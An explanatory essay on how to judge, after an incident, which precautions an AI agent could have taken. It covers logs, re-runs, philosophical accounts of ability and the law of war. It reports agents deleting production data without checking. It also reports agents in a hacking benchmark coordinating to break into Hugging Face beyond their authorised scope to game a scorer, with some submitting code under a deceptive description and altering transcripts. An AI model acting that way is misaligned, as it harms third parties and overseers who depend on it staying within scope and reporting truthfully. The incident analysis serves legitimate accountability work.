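# Judging after an incident which precautions an AI agent could feasibly have taken

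## What has to be decided after an AI agent has caused harm?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text for a person to use or ignore, an agent can search files, write code, use login keys and call outside services without a person carrying out each step. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A single call to the company's cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups.

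After an accident like this, somebody (the company, an insurer, perhaps a court) has to decide whether the agent broke a rule. If the rule is "never delete customer data", they can decide by checking the record of what the agent did. But a rule may require only that the agent take every feasible precaution. They then also have to establish what the agent could have done at that moment, which is much harder because of how agents work.

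### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first assembles a prompt containing definitions of the available tools, a message on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and the user's request. The prompt and everything later added to it form the context. The model receives the context and replies. If the reply is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the software runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. A single turn can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

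The context also has a maximum length. When a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation so far. A file name that appeared at step 3 may be gone by step 60. Anyone asking what information an agent had at a given step needs the context as it stood at that step, because the full history can include information the agent no longer had.

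The reply itself comes out one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic for a toy customer-service agent with four candidate tokens. The model gives each candidate a raw score: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. A formula then turns the scores z into probabilities:

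p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At T = 1 the four probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 then determines the token, so the toy agent usually looks up the order and denies the request about one time in fifty. The chance of a denial rises to 7.9% at T = 2 and falls to 0.1% at T = 0.5. The chosen token is added to the context, and the model scores the candidates for the next position, repeating this until the reply ends.

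A different token often changes only the wording of a chat reply, but it can lead an agent to make a different tool call, which returns a different result and changes the context for every later step. Operators can make the model always take the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random. Hydari and Iqbal point out that some variation remains, because live data changes between runs and the way a provider's servers group requests can shift the scores slightly.

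### Snapshots, scaffolds and logs

An investigator has to know exactly which agent was running, and a product name may not be enough. A model snapshot is one fixed set of a model's trained weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the scores. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each of the company's model IDs maps to a single snapshot, and an updated version ships under a new ID. For some older models, though, the company also accepts a short alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models in that family. Anthropic also notes that even when the weights stay fixed, it can change the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic around a model, and that these changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

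The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and budget of steps. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of a coding agent that leaves a bug unfixed because its scaffold passes on only some of the terminal's error messages. The agent is the model and scaffold together, so judging it involves little need to settle whether the failure was the model's. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and model together. Anthropic also reports that the choice of harness substantially affects how well agents do in long coding jobs, so the same model snapshot in two scaffolds is, in effect, two agents with different abilities.

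A log is the stored record of what the agent received, wrote and did, and a transcript is the log of one run. Ezell and colleagues want logs to cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and they ask developers to report the exact version of the model and the system. Hydari and Iqbal would also record retries, guardrail decisions and the action that the software extracted from each reply, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged. Even a complete transcript may be wrong about what happened outside the agent. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but confirming that a reservation exists requires checking the airline's database.

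### Why a rule may stop at feasible precautions

Under a rule that forbids harm, fault depends only on the result. An agent that checked everything it could and then deleted a file that somebody had mislabelled is at fault, and an agent that checked nothing and got lucky is not. Requiring every imaginable precaution is no better, because after any accident someone can think of another check the agent could have made.

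The law of war requires only feasible precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, conclude that state practice has made a duty in nearly the same words part of customary law. Under Article 58, the subject of *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017), defenders must also take precautions "to the maximum extent feasible".

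*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target does not guarantee a correct result. An army need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it must use the most effective means reasonably available to it, and a commander in doubt must get more information before attacking. Lack of time is only a partial excuse. Quéguiner accepts a faster procedure for targets that appear suddenly, provided it leaves room for practical precautions.

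Article 57 was written in the 1970s for human planners, but its structure also applies to AI agents. An agent does not choose its own tools or permissions, so it makes no sense to fault it for skipping a backup that its permissions ruled out. Faulting it makes more sense if it could have made the backup and had reason to question what it was about to delete. For an agent, a feasible precaution is a protective step that was open to it and within its ability at the time, and that would have been suggested by information it had or could have got.

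A drawback of this limit is that the verdict depends on what a particular agent could have done at the time. Suppose two agents delete the same folder with the same command, and only one of them could have made a working backup first. The rule faults that agent for not making the backup and excuses the other for the same omission. A fixed standard that ignored ability would avoid what may seem like leniency toward incompetent agents, but any rule that keeps the word "feasible" requires finding out what the particular agent could have done. That also requires some analysis of what "could have" means.

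### An invented case: the deleted folder

The following case and its figures are invented. A bookkeeping firm runs an agent on its file server. One Tuesday afternoon the main disk is almost full, and an employee asks the agent to free at least 40 gigabytes. The firm's standing instructions, which the scaffold places at the top of every context, require the agent to take every feasible precaution against losing data before it deletes anything. The agent has tools for running commands on the server and asking the employee questions, and a limit of 40 steps.

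At step 4 the agent lists the disks. The output includes a second disk with 200 gigabytes free, and the agent has permission to write to it. At step 6 it lists the largest folders on the main disk, by name and size only. At steps 7 and 8 it deletes two folders with "cache" in their names, 6 gigabytes in all. Both contain only temporary copies that programs can make again. At step 9 the agent writes that a 38-gigabyte folder named export_cache looks like another old cache and is safe to remove, then deletes it with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. At step 10 it reports that it has freed 44 gigabytes.

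The folder held eleven years of a customer's records. A former employee had put them there during an office move, and no other copy existed. The firm's log contains the full transcript and the model ID, but not the random numbers used in sampling.

Step 9 is the decision point, the step at which the agent took the harmful action or had its last chance to avert the harm. The firm's investigators are considering three precautions. The agent could have listed the contents of export_cache, which takes one command and would have printed several hundred file names with the customer's name in them, but this would have helped only if the output had changed what the agent did next. It could have copied the folder to the second disk before deleting it, which would have preserved the records even if nothing had ever identified them as records. Or it could have asked the employee, who was at her desk,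 though the answer would have helped only if she knew what was in the folder or went to look. Asking is a normal thing to expect of an agent. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists asking a clarifying question instead of guessing among the behaviours that developers can check for in a coding agent. The agent had 31 steps left, enough for any of these precautions.

### What the harmful run proves

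From the transcript alone, the investigators know that the agent deleted the folder without first listing its contents, making a copy or asking. They also know that it can run a listing command, because it ran one at step 6. But they know very little about whether it could have protected the records at step 9. Given the same context, this agent might nearly always look inside a folder before deleting it, in which case Tuesday's run was a rare exception. Or it might have botched a 38-gigabyte copy every time. The transcript is consistent with both possibilities. Similarly, in Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, one run in fifty ends in a denial, and somebody who had only that run would not see the outcomes that the same scores made far more likely.

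The deletion also does not show what kind of failure occurred. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and they stress that these labels describe behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. The missing file names suggest a failure of observation. Treating the word "cache" as proof that a folder is disposable would be a failure of understanding. If the risk figured in the agent's processing and the agent went ahead anyway, that would be a failure of decision-making. The sentence the agent wrote at step 9 makes a mistyped path unlikely, so this was probably not a failure of execution, but Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process behind an action.

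Asking the agent afterwards doesn't help much either. The PocketOS agent's confession became Live Science's headline. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, a Claude agent tells the owner of the lost notes, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Such a confession is another sampled reply, generated from a context that now includes the loss and the complaint about it, so it doesn't measure what the agent could have done before the loss.

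Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the harmful run, mainly from re-runs, in which they restart the agent from a reconstructed earlier state. Chance variation, changed versions, failure to elicit the agent's full abilities, and hindsight can all mislead them.

The most obvious problem with rerunning the agent is chance. An agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, according to Anthropic, and it may fail a task that it passed on the previous run. If the bookkeeping firm restarts its agent once and the agent lists the folder, both that result and the original deletion may be due to chance. A change of version is harder to notice. Six months later, the same product name may refer to a different snapshot, or to the same snapshot in a revised scaffold, and the test then describes a different agent from the one that deleted the files.

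Elicitation means the prompting, tools, extra attempts or training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. When testers do this badly, a capable agent looks incapable. Anthropic warns that with the most advanced models, a success rate of zero over many attempts most often means the task is broken. Testers can also overstate what the agent could have done, if their hints lead it to make a check that it would never have made in the firm's own set-up.

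Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Everyone who reads this log already knows what was in export_cache, so the name looks obviously misleading to them. But at step 9 it was the third folder with "cache" in its name, and the first two had been caches.

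## What does it mean that an agent could have taken a precaution?

Two investigators at the bookkeeping firm could agree on every fact about step 9 and still disagree about whether the agent could have copied the folder. One says it could, because the second disk had free space and the agent had 31 steps left. The other says an agent with these weights and this context almost never makes a copy, so it couldn't. They disagree about what "could" means. Philosophers have studied the word because of the principle that nobody is obligated to do what they cannot do, which is close to the firm's rule. States have had to define it for commanders in war.

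### Success, given an attempt

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, defend the principle that a person ought to do something only if it is feasible for that person. They propose that an act is feasible if the person would have a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. They reject logical possibility as a definition because it is too broad. No law of logic or nature stops someone with no medical training from completing a delicate brain operation, but the operation is infeasible for that person because an attempt would be so unlikely to succeed. They also reject defining feasibility by how likely the person is to do the act. A lazy father will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of watching his daughter's hockey game, but going is still feasible because he would probably get there if he tried.

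Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from a looser formula, that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Much of the later literature spells out this "could" as a probability of success given an attempt. If nobody does the thing by accident, the account splits the chance of its happening into two parts:

P(does it) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries)

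If the father has a 2% chance of trying and a 95% chance of getting there if he tries, the chance that he turns up is 1.9%, but the feasibility of the trip depends only on the 95%. For an AI agent, the last term is its ability, meaning how reliably it carries out a precaution when it is set to do so. The figure on the left is its disposition, provided nobody has told it to take the precaution. A low disposition can come from rare attempts or from failed ones, and only the failed ones count against ability. The investigator who said that this agent almost never makes a copy was describing its disposition.

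Machine-learning researchers use the same words differently. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) defines accuracy as the chance p that a model solves a question in one attempt. Capability concerns whether the model can generate a correct answer at all, which typically means that p is above a cut-off between 0.1% and 1%. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) calls a task "feasible" only if the probability of success exceeds zero by a set margin, which excludes lucky guesses. Neither definition includes whether the model is trying to succeed. This matters little for reasoning problems, because the prompt asks for the solution. But the firm's agent had only one chance to make a copy, and nobody asked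 it to. If it made a copy in one of fifty re-runs, that would be little evidence of how well it copies when it tries.

### When somebody cannot try

The best-known objection to the conditional account concerns people who are unable to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A host offers a guest a bowl of candy that includes small red sugar balls. The guest has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but his aversion makes him unable to choose to, so he can't take one. The conditional account wrongly implies that he can.

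Donald Davidson tried to repair the account by replacing the attempt with suitable beliefs and desires, but according to the encyclopedia, Lehrer's guest cannot have the desire either. Other philosophers define ability as a disposition to do something when trying, as glass is disposed to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that these theories have some of the same problems.

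David Estlund, another defender of the conditional account, replies that being unwilling to do something doesn't make a person unable to do it. A lecturer may be certain never to dance like a chicken in front of a class and still be able to. Likewise, if people are too selfish to bring themselves to do their share, that doesn't show that they can't. I think this is right about the lazy father, but it doesn't answer the candy example, because the guest's problem isn't selfishness or a preference for something else.

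The two cases look alike from outside because neither person tries, but the two people respond differently to reasons. The father would get out of bed if he heard that his daughter had broken her leg, while the guest would not take the red candy no matter what anyone offered him.

Some psychological obstacles don't raise this difficulty. Brennan and Southwood suggest that it may be infeasible for a recovering alcoholic to drink just one glass of wine. He can try to stop at one, but he will probably fail, so the conditional account correctly implies that drinking just one is infeasible.

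A failed attempt also doesn't prove that an agent lacked the ability to succeed. A good golfer who misses an easy putt presumably had the ability to hole it, yet it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, because she did try. A probability of success handles this case better than a claim about what she would have done, since one miss is compatible with a success rate of 95%. On Romy Jaster's "success view", as the encyclopedia summarises it, an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to act. Investigators can estimate this proportion for an AI agent by re-running it.

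### Ability in general and on the occasion

A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball can serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she still has her training but can't serve now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Tony Honoré and Alfred Mele, says that she has the general ability to serve in both situations but the specific ability only in the first.

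A test of whether a model can write copy commands measures a general ability, whereas the firm's rule concerns what the agent could do at step 9. Suppose an administrator had withdrawn the agent's permission to write to the second disk on Monday. On Tuesday the agent would still have known how to copy files, but it would have had nowhere to save the copy. Randolph Clarke, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argues that a person is in an ordinary sense unable to act if something outside their control would stop them, even if they keep the general capacity to do so. A rule limited to feasible precautions needs this stricter sense of ability.

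Mele also separates simple ability from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll one in the simple sense, but had no control over the result. Similarly, if the agent deleted nothing in one re-run because it mistyped the path, that run would be no evidence that it could protect the records intentionally.

An investigator can also take "the occasion" too literally, by holding fixed the weights, the context, the random numbers and every other physical detail. On that reading, the agent deletes the folder every time, and no precaution it omitted was possible. The encyclopedia describes a family of theories on which being able to do something means doing it in some possible situation that meets a condition C, and the theories differ over C. For the firm, C should hold fixed what the agent had to work with: its snapshot and scaffold, the context, the permissions,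 the remaining steps and the state of the disks. It should leave open the random draws and whether the agent attempts the precaution, because holding the omission fixed would excuse every breach of the rule.

### What trying could mean for a model

Whether a language model can literally try to do anything is contested, but the investigators only need a way to tell attempts at a backup from other outputs. They can do this by changing details of the situation. Suppose that in a re-run the agent issues a command to copy export_cache to the second disk. If the command is an attempt at a backup, renaming the folder should change the source, and renaming the disk should change the destination. Rewording the employee's request should change neither. If the agent produces the same command whatever the folder is called, any successful copy is a coincidence. An attempt in this sense can still fail,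 for instance because the command times out halfway through.

The easiest way to get the agent to attempt a precaution is to instruct it to. Investigators could restore the context at step 9, add an instruction to copy the folder before deleting it, and measure how often the agent makes a complete copy. This raises the rate of attempts close to 100% and so isolates the success rate given an attempt, which is what matters on the conditional account. The instruction is a fair stand-in for trying as long as it only sets the goal, as "Copy this folder to another disk first" does. Adding "This folder contains the only copy of a customer's records" would give the agent a fact it didn't have, and supplying a complete command with the right options would add skill. If the agent refuses or misreads the instruction, the run contains no attempt and provides no evidence about success.

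Even a well-chosen instruction names the precaution for the agent. The firm's standing instruction called for every feasible precaution without naming any, so thinking of the copy was part of the job. An agent might copy flawlessly on request without ever thinking of it unprompted. The instructed re-run therefore shows whether the agent could make the copy. Whether the agent's situation gave it reason to consider making one depends on the information it had.

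A harder question is whether training can leave an agent unable to try. Suppose the agent checks a folder's contents before deleting the folder, but only in 3% of runs. One could argue that it resembles Lehrer's guest, because its weights fix that rate in a given context and it has no separate will to overrule them. But the same argument would excuse every omission by every agent, since everything a model does depends on its weights. A rule requiring precautions would then require only what agents already do.

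Estlund's distinction is more useful here, provided investigators can apply it. If a short, neutral instruction raises the rate of checking from 3% to 97%, the agent was able to make the check, and its tendency to skip it resembles the father's laziness. If the agent refuses under every reasonable wording, perhaps because it was trained never to open other users' folders, it is much more like the guest. If only further training would get it to make the check, the result is a new snapshot, and that snapshot's success doesn't show that the old one was able to make the check. Some cases will fall in between, such as when one wording works and nine others don't, and no definition of ability will settle those neatly.

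Even if the agent could have made the check, it may not deserve blame in the way a person might. Brennan and Southwood separate what somebody ought to do from the attitudes appropriate towards what they did. The firm can conclude that its agent broke the rule without deciding whether it makes sense to resent a language model.

### "Feasible" in the law of war

States have faced a version of this problem since they agreed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Several declared how they understood its terms when they joined, and Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces their declarations on its page *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Canada reads "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Algeria refers to the circumstances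 and to the information and means available at the time.

The declarations differ on what a commander should have known. Austria judges a decision by the information "actually available" at the time. Belgium adds information that the commander could feasibly have obtained. Canada uses "reasonably available" information and rules out judging a decision on information that came to light later. This difference could matter a great deal in the deleted-folder case. The file names inside export_cache were not in the agent's context, so a narrow reading of "actually available" excludes them, but Belgium's wording covers them because the agent could have displayed them with one command. That wording suits an agent better, because an agent gets most of its information by asking for it and the narrow reading would reward one that never looked.

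A well-known precedent for the ban on using later information is the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic. In the autumn of 1944, while retreating from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark, he expected a Soviet pursuit and had the population removed and the province's housing, bridges and ports destroyed. The Soviet forces did not follow as he had expected. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the judgment of the American tribunal at Nuremberg that tried him. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the danger had not existed, but they held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Rendulic knew that Soviet troops had land routes and ships they could use to cut him off, and extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge.

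According to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making*, the case produced a "Rendulic Rule" against second-guessing battlefield decisions made in difficult circumstances with limited information. The rule doesn't protect commanders who avoid learning the facts. The United Nations War Crimes Commission records that, in the same judgment, the tribunal held that a general in charge of occupied territory must demand further reports if the ones he receives are inadequate, and cannot use his failure to do so as a defence. Rendulic had little means of learning more about Soviet intentions, but the firm's agent could have looked inside the folder, so on this point it is more like the general who didn't ask for further reports.

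The precedent has limits because the tribunal was deciding criminal guilt and asked whether Rendulic had honestly judged the destruction necessary. T.M.C. Asser Press (2023) describes a volume on the case that uses recently discovered documents to challenge his claim that he had. An AI agent's honest belief would be even harder to establish, but feasibility doesn't depend on it. The investigators need to know what information the agent had at step 9 and what it could have obtained.

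### Three conditions of feasibility

A feasible precaution has to meet three conditions: an open option, available information and ability.

An option is open if the agent's tools, permissions, remaining steps and surroundings allow it. The agent may itself have closed an option. Brennan and Southwood discuss Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six but goes to a film at five, in a cinema 65 minutes away. By five he can no longer keep his promise, but it seems too generous to say that this leaves him under no obligation. If the firm's agent had filled the second disk with temporary files at step 5, it could not have copied the folder at step 9. The investigators should then ask whether leaving enough room was a feasible precaution at step 5.

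The information condition covers what was in the agent's context and what it could have found by taking a step it had reason to take. If the agent had reason to doubt that the folder was disposable, it had enough information to think of checking the folder or backing it up, even if it didn't know the records were there.

An agent's ability to take a precaution is the probability that it would have succeeded if it had tried, in its actual set-up. Whoever writes or applies the rule decides how high that probability must be, since "reasonable probability" has no fixed value.

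Whether an agent could have taken a precaution is a separate question from whether the precaution would have prevented the loss. An agent may be able to ask a question even if the answer would be useless. Whether the precaution was worth taking is also a separate question. Canada's declaration includes military considerations in the meaning of "feasible", so on that reading a precaution can be infeasible because its military disadvantages are too great. If the firm also called a precaution infeasible when it wasn't worth taking, readers couldn't tell whether the firm had found that the agent couldn't make the copy or that a copy wasn't worth the time. Re-runs can help with the first finding, but the second depends on what the firm values.

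### The three precautions at step 9

Listing the contents of export_cache was an option available to the agent and, given the similar command at step 6, clearly within its ability. The agent also had reason to look, because it knew only the folder's name and size, its standing instructions required precautions before any deletion, and the command it was about to use bypassed the recycle bin. It is uncertain whether seeing the output would have stopped the deletion. If the precaution is "list the contents", that uncertainty is about the precaution's effect. If the investigators describe the precaution as "check whether the folder holds anything valuable", the agent's ability to take it includes recognising that the records are valuable. The investigators should choose one description before they run any tests, or they may count the same weakness twice.

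Copying the folder was also an available option, and the reasons for doubt that justified looking inside also justified making a backup. A complete copy would almost certainly have been effective, and the agent could still have freed the 38 gigabytes on the main disk. But it is unclear whether the agent was able to make such a copy, because the transcript doesn't show it copying a folder of any size, and skill with small files may not extend to a folder that takes several minutes to transfer.

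The agent needed only the question tool and a sentence to ask the employee. It had reason to try even without knowing whether she was at her desk. It could probably have written a clear question, though "Can I delete the old cache?" would have invited a quick yes, while "Do you know what is in export_cache?" might have prompted her to look. Most of the doubt is about how she would have answered, and so about whether asking would have worked.

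The same conditions apply to steps 7 and 8, when the agent deleted two other folders with "cache" in their names without looking inside. It could have listed the contents of those folders just as easily. The investigators may find that the size of export_cache, more than six times that of the other two folders combined, gave the agent an additional reason to check. Without a difference like this in what the agent knew, if it broke the rule by not looking at step 9, it also broke the rule at steps 7 and 8, even though those deletions caused no harm.

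## What do the logs show?

The bookkeeping firm's transcript shows that the agent took none of the three precautions at step 9. To judge whether it could have taken them, the investigators also need facts about things the agent didn't touch, such as how much space was left on the second disk when the deletion ran. A log that stores only the agent's messages and commands doesn't include these facts.

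### What a log has to hold

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. They chose these items to help find the causes of an incident, but most are also relevant to one of the three conditions of feasibility.

| Condition | What the log must hold | What the firm has for step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Open option | The definitions and limits of the agent's tools, the permissions in force, the state of the disks and services it could reach, the time, and the steps left | The tool definitions, a disk reading from step 4 and a count of 31 remaining steps. The permissions are on the server, where somebody may have changed them since. |
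| Available information | The exact context the model received at that step, and what the agent would have found if it had looked | The full context. The folder is gone, but the server's search index still holds its file names and sizes. |
| Ability | The model snapshot, the scaffold version and the sampling settings, including the temperature and ideally the random numbers | The model ID and the scaffold's configuration file, but no random numbers |

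Information about the state of the environment is easily lost. The agent listed the disks at step 4 and deleted the folder at step 9, and another program could have filled the second disk in between. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. For the firm, that means the server's own record of disk space on Tuesday afternoon. Limits on the tools also matter, because a 38-gigabyte copy takes several minutes. If the scaffold stops every command after two minutes, a single copy command would have failed however well the agent wrote it.

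Records of an agent's permissions need dates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes changes to an agent's permissions in the context that monitoring should preserve. If an administrator reacts to the loss by tightening the agent's permissions on Wednesday, investigators who read them off the server on Thursday would wrongly conclude that the agent could never have written to the second disk.

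Mahale (2026) argues in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that without the random numbers, an analyst may be unable to tell which step of a run caused the outcome. His example is a toy process that begins with two coin tosses, each scored 0 or 1. The first toss affects nothing. A later step copies the second toss nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the second toss and that step's result. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

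If the analyst redraws the irrelevant toss and reruns everything after it with new random numbers, the average outcome falls to 0.5, but only because the second toss is redrawn too. Redrawing the second toss directly also gives 0.5, so the two tosses look equally important. If the analyst instead reuses the recorded random numbers for the later steps, redrawing the irrelevant toss changes nothing, while redrawing the second still lowers the average to 0.5. This method still fails in the one run in ten where the later step reverses the toss, because the two contributions to the outcome cancel exactly and the toss that matters also appears to have no effect.

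The missing random numbers therefore make it harder for the firm to work out which of the agent's earlier steps led to the deletion. They matter much less for judging the agent's ability, which is its success rate over many draws.

### What the law requires and what firms keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. According to Mahale, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, so people can ask for explanations of decisions sixteen months before the duty to keep the supporting logs takes effect.

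The delay makes little difference to the bookkeeping firm, since an agent that tidies a file server is probably not on the Annex III list. Even for systems on the list, Mahale argues that nobody has established what an agent's records must contain for investigators to work out causes from them.

Incident reports don't supply the missing information. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting across the field. The European Commission's draft template has fields for a product's database ID, serial or batch number, and software version, as well as what went wrong and the likely cause. These details would help identify the agent, but they wouldn't show what was in its context when it acted. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that some agents' memory systems may not support investigation. If an agent carries notes from one session to the next and overwrites them,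 the notes it was using when the incident happened may no longer exist.

Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some approved customers to store nothing unless the law required it. A company that relies on its provider's copy and discovers a loss after six weeks may therefore have no log to examine. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer wherever an agent does risky work, even before anything has gone wrong.

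### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had far more logs than the bookkeeping firm does, but they could not question or re-run the main model.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that its products have. Some workloads in this research environment were supposed to run with no internet access or tools, while others had limited use of a browser or could install software packages. Anyone judging which options a particular agent had would therefore need the settings for that agent's run.

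The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent passes a task by breaking into a program through a specified flaw and retrieving hidden data. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended.

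On 8 July one of these agents began leaving messages for others in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had already worked out the hidden data by other means, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online, and eventually ran their own code on the company's servers.

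As METR understands it, the scorer never ran the check that the agents were trying to get around. They could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

### How METR investigated

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

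The investigation covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and addressed seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. None of the questions was about what else the agents could have done, so the evidence on feasibility was collected only incidentally.

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that this set contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

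The researchers tested this larger set with 100 randomly chosen messages. They traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced each one and found a likely source for another six. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it, because some broke off early and others had lost stretches when an agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state.

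A reset could also erase part of the agent's context. One agent came across messages it had written before a reset and wrote that it did not remember sending them. An investigator who assumed that it still had everything it had read or written would overestimate the information available to it.

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed these from moments when an agent received the current time, for example by running a date command, and estimated the times in between. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. METR expects estimates to be least reliable where known times are sparse or near the ends of transcripts. A nine-hour error could reverse the order of two events, such as an agent reading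 a warning and taking the action it warned about.

Agents had themselves altered about 7% of the transcripts in places, although METR found only small and obvious tests.

The most serious limitation was that the researchers delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

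This tendency is a particular problem for judging feasibility, because if an agent wrote that it had no alternative, an analyst that adopts its point of view may report that as fact. It is better for the analyst to list the tools and permissions the agent had before reading any of the agent's reasoning, and for a person to check the list against the configuration.

### Could the agents have stayed out?

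The simplest precaution was to leave Hugging Face alone. Every agent could have done this by not sending the commands, which required no tool or permission and very little skill. An agent with an impossible task might have expected to fail the test if it stayed out, but that is a drawback of the precaution and doesn't make it infeasible.

The transcripts contain unusually direct evidence that the agents had the relevant information. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found that agents often wrote such things, and found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Its first search for these statements covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is too few to estimate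 a precise rate.

It is harder to judge whether the agents could have warned a person. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, but none did so. An AI analyst attributed this partly to agents writing that reporting wasn't their task, and partly to their seeing no easy way to do it. One agent wrote, "We can notify? No user." But METR notes that the agents making such remarks never looked for a way to report. The remark shows that the agent had no person to reply to in its conversation, but other routes may have existed, depending on the tools and services it could reach.

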